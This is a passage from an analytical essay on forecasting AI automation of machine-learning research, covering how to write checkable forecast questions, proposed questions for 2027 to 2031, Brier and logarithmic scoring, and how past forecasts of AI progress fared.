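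One year of data can't easily separate the two possibilities. Suppose two laboratories both start at twice the old pace. The first stays at that pace, while the second speeds up by a further 20% each time it makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. After one year, the first has made 2 years of progress at the old pace and the second about 2.5, both well within METR's range of 1.3x to 3x. After two years, the first has made 4 years of progress and the second about 7.2. If METR or another outside group can repeat the measurement in late 2027 and 2028, the difference should be easy to see.

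The measurements may not stay useful for the full five years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. Once the best models solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, their scores can hardly rise, so a laboratory that is still accelerating will seem to have slowed down.

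## Writing a forecast that can be checked

A measurement such as a reviewer's score or a speed-up becomes a forecast once someone states what value it will reach and by when. Forecasts about AI research have often left out a detail needed to judge whether they were right. Good resolution criteria specify seven things in advance: the event, the threshold for success, the number of attempts developers must disclose, the help people may give, the judge, the date, and what happens if the needed data never appear.

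### Seven things to settle in advance

The team behind the State of AI Report, an annual review of AI, publishes predictions and grades them a year later. One of the nine open forecasts in its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is "AGI 2027". This forecast gives a date but barely specifies an event, since some people use AGI for a system that can do most office work and others require it to outperform nearly every professional.

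In 2025, the State of AI Report team predicted that open-ended agents would make "a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end". Before grading the forecast, the team explained in *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* how much human help it would allow. A person could choose the broad field and provide access to a laboratory, but could not supply the central idea. Three groups then reported discoveries by their systems, and the team graded the forecast as partly correct because experts did not broadly agree that the discoveries were significant. The forecast had set no threshold for "meaningful". It could have required, for example, that three outside specialists each judge the result good enough for a particular journal. The rule on human help was clearer, but the team may not have applied it strictly, since one of the three systems was Google's co-scientist, which the team had earlier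 described as working in a process that people lead.

The 2024 forecast that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper by an AI scientist came true when a workshop accepted one by The AI Scientist. Lu and colleagues disclosed that they had submitted three papers. The forecast would also have come true if they had submitted 300 and mentioned only the one that was accepted.

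The choice of judge can change an answer by a factor of two. According to METR's *Notas de investigación*, people who maintain software projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. If an agent passes 80% of the tests, its success rate as judged by maintainers would be about 40%.

Forecasts with dates are sometimes graded too early. In its 2026 report, the State of AI team graded as partly correct a forecast that opposition to data centres would sway American elections that November, although the effect on the results was still unknown. The team argues that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast," so it accepts that a firm deadline will make some forecasts count as wrong even though they come true soon afterwards.

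Sometimes nobody publishes the data needed to check a forecast. The team had also predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents, and that spending on advertising for such agents would reach $5 billion. It could establish neither, so it recorded a miss. That rule is defensible, but readers can't tell from the score whether the evidence contradicted a forecast or nobody could check it. The AI Futures Project had a similar problem with its scenario's prediction about computing power. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, it guessed that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, but it couldn't rule out a larger run because companies disclose so little.

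Outsiders can't check even a precisely worded forecast if only a company has the numbers. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that would let a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks in a thirtieth of the usual time. Outsiders don't know the company's computing budget, and the company might never run agents this way.

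### When authorship rules decide the answer

In June 2026, 118 people on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at 63% that a paper with an AI as an author will appear before 2028 at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the leading machine-learning conferences (*Will a paper with an AI as an author be published*). The outcome depends on whether the conferences allow an AI to be listed as an author, as well as on whether AI can do research at their level.

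NeurIPS ruled in 2025 that "only humans are eligible to be authors", according to *NeurIPS LLM policy on authorship and disclosure* (2026). For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) required every author to have an active profile on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, listing their employers and conflicts of interest such as close relatives and former supervisors. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* restricts authorship to "individuals who made a significant contribution to the research", which someone could in theory stretch to cover an AI. ICLR's policy on language models doesn't explicitly ban AI authors, but it makes authors responsible for any falsehood an AI puts in their paper, and a program can't take responsibility in that sense.

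Time is also short, because ICLR allowed nobody to add authors to papers for its 2027 conference after September 11, 2026. Unless one of those papers already lists an AI, a positive answer would most likely have to come from ICML or NeurIPS in 2027. Even if AI can certainly write an acceptable paper, the probability of a positive answer is no higher than the chance that one of these conferences accepts an AI as a named author, by changing its rules or by overlooking the name. About 10–15% seems more reasonable than 63%, unless whoever resolves the question also counts papers by people who credit an AI with the work.

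Forecasters may have begun to notice this. Another Metaculus page showed the same question at 80% in September 2025, and a third showed it at 72% that October. But the estimate would also have fallen because time was passing without such a paper.

A betting market on the same event has already failed to measure what AI could do. Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025) would resolve as yes only if one of the three conferences published a paper that "lists an AI as an author". People traded about $30,000 on it, and it resolved as no. In the same year, reviewers at an ICLR workshop scored one of The AI Scientist's papers above the usual threshold, and ACL accepted Zochi's paper for its main conference. Neither paper could have changed the result, because Lu and colleagues withdrew the first and ACL was not one of the three conferences.

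Conferences can also restrict AI-written text. NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, and it required the 2026 submissions to be substantially human-written. NeurIPS reported that a detector found signs of AI writing throughout 273 of the 969 submissions. The outcome of a forecast about acceptances on that track would depend partly on how strictly the organisers enforced their rule.

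Another Metaculus question avoids the problem of names. It is about when one of the top 50 scientific journals in the Scimago ranking will first publish an "AI-written" paper. In January 2025, the median answer on Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* was June 2029. It moved to September 2028 by August 2025 and to November 2027 by June 2026, so the median date became 19 months earlier over about 17 months. Only 23 people had contributed forecasts, and their combined answer still gave a 25% chance of a date after May 2030.

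This question has a different weakness, because "AI-written" could describe a paper whose author did all the research and asked a language model to write it up. Several of the highest-ranked journals mainly publish reviews of earlier research, so the first such paper might contain no new research at all. It could also go unnoticed if its authors didn't disclose that they used AI.

A better question would be about what the AI did. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* now requires every paper to include a section disclosing whether AI proposed or refined hypotheses, helped to design experiments, implemented methods or interpreted results. A forecaster could ask when ICLR will first accept a main-conference paper whose authors disclose that AI did most of the work in all four. ICLR only recommends that authors disclose whether AI found the research topic, so the forecast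 would need a separate statement about who chose it.

### A company that grades itself

OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern lacked most of what a checkable forecast needs. In October 2025, Sam Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. "Plausible" could mean 30% or 80%, and interns vary too much for "intern-level" to set a clear standard.

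In March 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described OpenAI's goal as an "autonomous" research intern for tasks that take a person a few days. When OpenAI declared success in September, it defined the intern as a system that does well-defined tasks "under human direction". Someone who had bet against an autonomous intern could reasonably have refused to pay, although OpenAI may have meant the same thing all along.

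The September definition also sets no minimum success rate, so one success on a three-day task would meet it, and so would success on nine such tasks out of ten. OpenAI says it reached the goal "according to our measurements", but the claim depends on tasks several times as long as any for which it quotes an intervention rate. The longest tasks with a quoted rate take a person four to eight hours, and OpenAI's agents often needed help even with those.

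OpenAI's agents clearly do useful directed work, so the claim could be true on a sensible definition. A version that outsiders could have checked might have looked like this:

> In September 2026, an outside evaluator draws 100 tasks at random from those that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents that month. Before each task began, two researchers had estimated that it would take a person 16 to 40 hours. OpenAI meets its goal if the agents complete at least 60 of the tasks to the evaluator's satisfaction, with no more than one hour of human help on each. If OpenAI refuses access, it has not met the goal.

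People who thought 60 tasks was too many or an hour was too little would have had to say so in 2025, before anyone knew the result. OpenAI could still publish criteria like these for the automated researcher it plans to have by March 2028.

### Forecasts that depend on other events

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event, assuming that another happens. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute collected some in an August 2025 pilot with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They wanted to know whether AI progress would become three times as fast, so they asked participants to estimate the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years to the start of 2024.

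METR reports that the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants then assumed that AI systems would do better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap between the groups shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

Such an indicator is worth tracking because the sceptics have said in advance what would change their minds. If agents start to win at month-long projects, the two groups should nearly agree about the chance of a threefold acceleration, and neither can easily dismiss the result. The groups remained far apart under some other conditions. The experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. Even when they assumed a threefold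 acceleration, the groups still disagreed about the chance of extreme social events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year.

RE-Bench was not a useful indicator. It is METR's set of AI research tasks that take a person about a day, and both groups agreed that a score above human performance would tell them little. Many participants already expected AI to reach that level by 2027. The arithmetic of conditional forecasts shows why this matters. Let A be the acceleration and B the test result. Then

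P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + P(not B) × P(A if not B),

and since the last term can't be negative, P(A if B) is at most P(A) / P(B). Someone who gives the acceleration an 8% chance and the test result a 90% chance can therefore go no higher than 8.9% when the result arrives. One participant also objected that RE-Bench captures little of the novelty and open-ended planning that would speed up research most, so even a surprising score might have meant little.

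METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete on the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement, but under the same formula, the published medians support this only if AI succeeds. Suppose a typical member of each group gave success a 30% chance. If AI failed, the superforecaster's 8% would fall to about 4% while the expert's 20% would stay about the same, widening the gap from 12 points to 16. Medians from so few people may not fit the formula exactly, so future surveys should ask for both forecasts, one if the indicator appears and one if it doesn't.

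The pilot's main event would also be hard to check. Comparing the effective compute of two very different models requires judging how much more useful the newer one is, and the rules leave this judgment to a "theoretical" panel of experts. Unless someone convenes a real panel, nobody will be able to say in 2029 who was right. METR saw signs that participants had understood the concepts differently, so some of the original 12-point gap may come from how they interpreted the terms.

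### Six questions for 2027 to 2031

The six questions below use the same rules. Before each study starts, the organisers publicly register it and the number of ideas, papers or people it will include, and they report results for all of them. People may pay the bills, set up accounts for the agent and stop it if it does something dangerous, but they must log any other help. Judges may not have a financial interest in the AI system. If several studies qualify, the one registered first decides the answer, because otherwise a few lucky results among many studies could decide it.

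If no suitable study starts in time, the question is void, because counting it as a no would penalise forecasters for a lack of funding. But if a registered study starts and its organisers publish nothing by the deadline, the answer is no, so that a developer can't avoid a no by keeping a bad result secret. A separate forecast can cover whether anyone will run such a study.

People who hold the fast view expect AI to automate months-long research projects by about 2028. The slow view, which is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's, is that AI will keep improving quickly at tasks where a machine can check success, but much more slowly at choosing questions and judging results. Nobody has published probabilities for these six questions, so the figures are rough estimates of what each view implies, and someone who holds either view could reasonably differ from them by ten points or more.

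> An independent group gives an AI agent the central questions of 20 unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $5,000 for each. The agent may report that it has failed. One author of the original paper grades each manuscript, along with two specialists who don't know that an AI wrote it. By December 31, 2027, will at least two of the three graders recommend acceptance at a leading conference for at least five of the 20?

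This test is a larger version of the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, with outside graders added in case the original authors prefer their own approach. A reported failure counts as a rejection, so an agent that honestly reports one loses only its chance of acceptance. The threshold of five makes a result less likely to be due to luck. An agent that earns such recommendations 10% of the time would pass only about 4% of the time, and one that earns them 40% of the time would pass about 95% of the time. The fast view implies roughly a 50% chance of a yes. The slow view implies about 5%, because agents would have to stop making the errors of judgement that made both papers fail in 2026.

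> This question resolves on **December 31, 2028**. Organisers give 200 machine-learning researchers the same small project, which runs from an open question to a written answer and takes about a week without AI. Half of the researchers, chosen by lottery, may use any AI system, and the other half may use none. Blind reviewers decide whether each answer meets a standard that the organisers published beforehand. Will the median working time needed to meet the standard be at least twice as long without AI as with it? If more than a fifth of either group drops out, the question is void.

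A fixed project prevents participants from holding back the tasks that suit AI best. The limit on dropouts partly deals with the loss of heavy AI users, which METR (2026) expected to get worse. Some people will still refuse to enter the lottery, so the organisers must report how many. The fixed standard prevents anyone from finishing sooner by doing worse work. This keeps speed separate from value, a distinction METR (2026) drew in its survey.

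If working times in each group typically differ from the median by a factor of about 2.2, a measured speed-up of 2x would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5x to 2.6x. At $150 an hour, the rate in METR's first trial, pay would come to about $900,000. The fast view implies about an 80% chance of a yes. The slow view implies perhaps 30%, because AI could make the coding very fast while people still had to plan the work and check the answer.

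> This question resolves on **December 31, 2028**. Organisers collect 100 research ideas on the same machine-learning topics. Human researchers, who may submit their best idea, provide 50, and an AI system generates and selects the other 50 itself. A lottery assigns each idea to a researcher who doesn't know its source and spends 100 hours carrying it out without changing the central method. At least three specialists who also don't know the source score each finished project. Will the AI ideas have an average overall score at least as high as the human ideas, with each project counted once?

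In the execution study by Si and colleagues, human ideas scored 0.56 points higher than AI ideas, but there were too few projects to rule out chance. If project scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of the gap would fall from about 0.37 points in that study to 0.24 with 100 projects. At the earlier study's rates, the whole test would cost about $280,000. The chance of a yes is around 65% on the fast view and 20% on the slow view. The 20% may be slightly too high, because people can submit their best ideas in this test, while nobody picks out the AI's best ideas.

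> By **December 31, 2029**, will the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR have accepted at least three papers by one AI system, with their main results confirmed by an outside team that inspected and reran the code? With the organisers' consent, a team must submit the first 20 papers that the system finishes, all to the same conference, and announce that number beforehand. People may choose the subfield, appear as authors if the rules require it, and correct formatting and references. They may not choose among papers, change their claims or write the replies to reviewers.

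A system whose papers each have a 5% chance of acceptance would get at least three accepted about 8% of the time, while one with a 25% chance would do so about 91% of the time. Requiring five acceptances would be too strict, since the better system would fail about 40% of the time. The code check guards against faults like the overlap between training and test data that The AI Scientist's reviewers missed.

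If the team submits such a batch to ICLR, each author may appear on at most 20 papers, and anyone on three or more must usually review at least six. ICLR gives "excessive spamming of the conference with slop papers" as one reason for such limits, so organisers may want paid reviewers for the experiment. The team should publicly announce only the number of papers and give the titles to the organisers, because reviewers must not know whose papers they are reading. After the decisions, ICLR publishes rejected and withdrawn papers with their authors' names, so outsiders can count the failures.

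The fast view implies about an 85% chance of a yes and the slow view about 40%. That 40% is the highest of the slow view's six probabilities because reviewers accept many papers that make a small, sound change to a known method, and an agent might write those without much judgement.

> Organisers choose 30 open-ended machine-learning questions. For each question, an AI agent and a researcher each write a paper, with one month and the same computing budget. The researcher must have published at least two papers at leading conferences, and may use only AI models that anyone could download by the end of 2026. Three specialists compare the two papers without knowing who wrote which. By December 31, 2030, will at least two specialists prefer the agent's paper for at least 15 of the questions?

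This question turns the condition in METR's pilot into a test. The restriction on the researcher's tools keeps the standard of comparison fixed. Without it, she would use the latest agent, and the agent would have to beat a researcher using that same agent. Models that people have downloaded will also still exist in 2030, whereas companies often withdraw models that run on their own servers. Since the pilot's main event was due before 2029, METR would have to ask for new conditional forecasts with a later date. The fast view implies roughly an 85% chance of a yes, against 20% on the slow view, so this question would distinguish the two views better than the one about the batch of submissions.

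> During 2029, an AI system receives a budget and an instruction to do useful machine-learning research on topics of its choice, and publishes the first 20 papers it finishes. Organisers draw another 20 at random from the papers that NeurIPS accepted that year. Three specialists read all later work that cites any of the 40, without knowing which group the cited paper belongs to, and ask the researchers who wrote the later work how they used the cited paper. By **December 31, 2031**, will research groups with no connection to the system have built on at least half as many of its papers as of the NeurIPS papers?

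This question comes closest of the six to testing research without human direction. Building on a paper means using its method, data or result in new research, so a citation in a list of related work doesn't count. The specialists should also exclude work in which an AI chose to build on the paper, since AI agents might be more likely to build on one another's research. ICLR's disclosure rules won't always reveal such cases, so the specialists have to ask.

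The chance of a yes is about 65% on the fast view and about 10% on the slow view. One reason the fast view's estimate isn't higher is that the papers have to appear in 2029, while in a simple model by Thomas Kwa, which METR published in February 2026, AI automates 99% of AI research and development only around 2032. An agent might also write 20 correct papers and still fail, if other researchers found little in them they wanted to use.

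## Scoring forecasts, and how past ones did

Once a forecast question has an answer, a scoring rule combines the stated probability and the outcome into one number. A forecaster's average score over many questions is their track record. Track records on AI are still short. Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores more often than overestimated them, but their errors about other kinds of progress went in both directions.

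### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 63% chance that a leading machine-learning conference would publish a paper with an AI as a named author before 2028. If this happens, they score

(1 − 0.63)² = 0.137,

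and if it doesn't, they score

(0 − 0.63)² = 0.397.

Someone who said 12%, because the conferences' rules make it unlikely, would score 0.774 if it happened and 0.014 if it didn't. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% every time.

The Brier score rewards people for saying what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability q but states p. Her expected score is

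q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on what she says, and the first is zero only if p equals q. If she believes 63% and says so, she expects to score 0.233. If she says 90% to sound confident, she expects 0.306. Some other rules reward exaggeration. If her score were the absolute difference between probability and outcome instead of its square, she would expect 0.466 for honestly saying 63% and only 0.37 for saying 100%.

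The logarithmic score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, and again lower is better. It also has the lowest expected value when p equals q. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
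| 63% | 0.137 | 0.397 | 0.462 | 0.994 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.605 |

When an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 99% chance gets a Brier penalty 21% larger than one who gave it 90%, but a logarithmic penalty twice as large. A forecaster who gave it 100% gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, so their average stays infinite however well they do later. The logarithmic score is therefore better at separating a forecaster who calls something nearly impossible from one who calls it unlikely, but one bad forecast can dominate a forecaster's average.

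### Dates and quantities

A forecast of a date can be split into yes-or-no questions. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters' median date for the first AI-written paper in a leading journal was November 2027, which means they gave a 50% chance that it would appear by then. They gave a 75% chance that it would appear by May 2030. If the paper appears in 2028, their Brier scores are 0.25 for the first question and 0.0625 for the second, an average of 0.156. More cut-off dates make the score more precise. Splitting the forecast also lets us start scoring it in November 2027, whether or not the paper exists by then. If the forecasters had given only a median, we could later tell whether it was too early or too late, but not whether they had been suitably unsure.

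For a quantity, the logarithmic score depends on how much probability the forecaster put near the true value. Suppose she is predicting a benchmark result between 0 and 100. She spreads half of her probability evenly between 30 and 40, which is 0.05 per point, and the other half evenly over the remaining 90 points, which is about 0.0056 per point. Someone who knew nothing would make a uniform forecast, with 0.01 on every point. In this version, her score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of her probability to the uniform one at the true value, so higher is better and a positive score means she beat the uniform forecast. If the result is 35, she put five times as much probability there and scores ln 5 ≈ 1.61. If it is 60, she put only 0.56 times as much there and scores −0.59.

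Many surveys ask for a range instead, such as one with an 80% chance of containing the answer. Over many questions, about 80% of such ranges should contain the truth. But a forecaster could also meet that target by giving extremely wide ranges on four questions out of five and extremely narrow ones on the fifth, so a good scoring rule also penalizes width. For an 80% range, the penalty is the width plus ten times the distance by which the truth falls outside. If a company's revenue turns out to be $30 billion, a forecast of $10–25 billion gets a penalty of 15 + 10 × 5 = 65, while $10–40 billion gets only 30. The factor of ten is 2 divided by the 20% chance of a miss, and it gives forecasters the lowest expected penalty when they report their honest range.

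### How many questions it takes

Luck has a large effect on any single score, so comparing forecasters requires several questions. The number depends on how much the forecasters disagree.

Suppose that each event in a set has a 60% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 60% and another always says 40%. When an event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.36, so the first gains 0.20 on the second. When it doesn't, she loses 0.20. Her average gain per question is

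0.20 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.04,

with a standard deviation of about 0.196. Over n independent questions, the standard error of that average is 0.196/√n. For the expected gain to equal two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for statistical significance, √n must be 2 × 0.196/0.04 ≈ 9.8, so n is about 96. Even with 96 questions, she has only about an even chance of reaching the threshold, because luck will push the actual gain below its expected value half the time. An 80% chance takes roughly 190 questions.

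Now suppose the true rate is 90%, and one forecaster says 90% and the other says 10%. The first gains or loses 0.80 against the second on each question, with an average gain of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.48. The same calculation gives 2.25, so three questions are enough. The formula is rough for so few questions, but the conclusion is sound. All three events will happen 73% of the time, and that result is 729 times as likely under the first forecaster's probabilities as under the second's.

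Real forecasters are usually closer together. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, compared a perfect forecaster, who knew every event's true probability, with others whose answers contained random errors. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project (the large study that first identified superforecasters), estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from luck.

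Few people will write 100 good questions about AI research, so asking about events on which people sharply disagree is more practical. For example, Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, while Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance at around 6%, using its own more precise definition. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, the 6% forecast will score 0.004, and a 60% forecast would score 0.36. The post also criticizes Anthropic for not making intermediate predictions, since these would have let people start checking sooner.

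The same arithmetic applies to the six questions proposed above for 2027 to 2031. If the fast view's probabilities are right, its total Brier score over the six should be about 1.6 points better than the slow view's, with a standard error of about 1.1. That is 1.5 standard errors, so the better view would probably finish ahead, but not by a convincing margin. About ten or eleven questions with similar gaps would bring the expected difference to two standard errors. The contest between an agent and a researcher on month-long projects (85% on the fast view, 20% on the slow view) contributes twice as much to the expected difference as the batch of 20 submitted papers (85% and 40%).

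All these numbers assume that the questions are independent, which questions about AI progress are not. One better model could raise the score on every benchmark, write more acceptable papers and speed up researchers' work, all in the same month. If each pair of questions has correlation ρ, then n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 96 questions are worth about nine, and no number of questions is worth more than ten. If the correlation among the six questions above were 0.2, they would be worth three. Sharp disagreements suffer less. At a correlation of 0.3, the forecasters who say 90% and 10% need five questions instead of three. Mixing topics also helps, because a shortage of computing power or a change in a conference's rules will affect some questions but not others.

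Scores based on the questions that resolve first can also be misleading. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench, a test that compares AI forecasters with people, has resolved only a fraction of its questions, mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has reason to question a test on which AI might do well, but the same problem affects any question about when something will happen. The early answers come only from events that happened early, so forecasters will look too cautious until the remaining questions resolve.

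### Benchmarks rose faster than forecasters expected

The largest test of expert forecasts began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which summarises the institute's September 2025 analysis, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

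| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On the Olympiad question, the gap between their scores depends on the scoring rule. The superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, both very poor. The logarithmic scores are 3.8 and 2.5, a much larger relative difference.

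How strongly the four results favour the experts depends on how closely the results are related. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' probabilities and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', a ratio of about 65. But if faster progress in language models lay behind all four, so that AI could win Olympiad gold only if it also reached the other three scores, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold. The experts put that at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%, a ratio of less than four.

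Over all 38 questions in the tournament, however, the experts were only about as accurate as the superforecasters. They were less accurate on the price of green hydrogen in 2024, which they expected to be $3.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Most individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend formula.

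The institute's expert panel made a similar error three years later. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), the coding test described earlier, to be 14%. That forecast was too low, as GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by around the start of 2026.

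This was a clear miss, but it is weaker evidence about AI's ability than the percentages suggest. The test had 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right about 5% of the time. If five such models took the test and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would get five or more right is about 22%. Forecasters who predict a record on a short test should allow for this luck, because the record is the best score among all the models.

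People who followed AI more closely did better over a shorter period. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly recruits from the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
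| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, although an announcement helped the FrontierMath forecasts. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the record from 2% to 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made after it were about 10% too high.

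Respondents could also give 80% ranges. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench contained the result, so they were slightly too wide, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did. One participant, writing for Planned Obsolescence, found a similar pattern in her own forecasts, which were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

### Where forecasters expected too much

Forecasters on earlier Metaculus questions may have erred in the opposite direction, expecting AI to progress faster than it did. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found some evidence of this, though not conclusive. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether something would happen by a certain date, the forecasters' probabilities implied that about 17 of the events would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a number that low would occur only about 2.5% of the time, but related questions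 make it less surprising.

Overconfidence was a clearer fault. On 16 questions about quantities, forecasters gave ranges that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. About eight of the answers should have fallen within those ranges, but only two did. Progress was faster than expected in eight of the 14 misses and slower in six.

A larger set of questions helps explain why studies disagree about whether forecasts run too high or too low. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a cash-prize tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, but forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new papers in various branches of machine learning.

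This is consistent with AI improving quickly on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag behind, but Prieto points out problems with this interpretation. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that do little AI work, and the number of new papers over six months may depend mostly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecasts beat a forecast that assumed no knowledge about 70% of the time, but their average logarithmic score of 0.70 was well below the 2.17 for all Metaculus questions about quantities.

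Individual enthusiasts have made larger errors. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. None did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.36. Elon Musk gave no numerical probability when he predicted that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. The same collection grades his prediction as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

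### Grading a scenario

Scoring a detailed scenario as one yes-or-no forecast would be unfair, because each extra detail makes the whole story less probable. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario from April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the team chose a detailed story, even though it was less likely to come true than a vague one, because specific claims give people something to test. The scenario's overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began.

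The AI Futures Project scored its AI 2027 scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. For example, if the scenario has a benchmark rising by ten points in a period and it rises by five, progress is at half the predicted pace. By early 2026, measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the scenario's descriptive predictions, such as that coding agents would be useful but unreliable, were on schedule.

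The 65% depends on several choices, including averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, which the team considers less informative than predictions about AI's abilities. The results for coding depend on which version of the forecast one grades. The length of coding task that AI could complete 80% of the time was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the team's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in the team's published graph, which contained an error.

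Some individual predictions were too high and others too low. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, which could reflect slower progress or faulty problems in the benchmark. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The predicted speed-up in AI research was well behind schedule, mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the starting point, which was how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

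The team then used the grade to adjust its dates. The scenario's fastest phase starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start to December 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to mid-2028.

This calculation assumes a constant pace, but the pace may have changed. *AI 2027* predicted that at the end of 2026, AI would be making progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was also about 1.9, and METR guessed that AI caused most of the increase. The two figures measure somewhat different things, and METR's has a wide margin of error. But a prediction that looked badly behind schedule in early 2026 looked close to correct by the end of the year, so the date when a scenario is graded can matter as much as the method.

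The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, so it had an interest in the result. But it published the individual predictions and outcomes in a spreadsheet, so anyone who prefers different weights can recalculate the grade.

### Predictions about research agents

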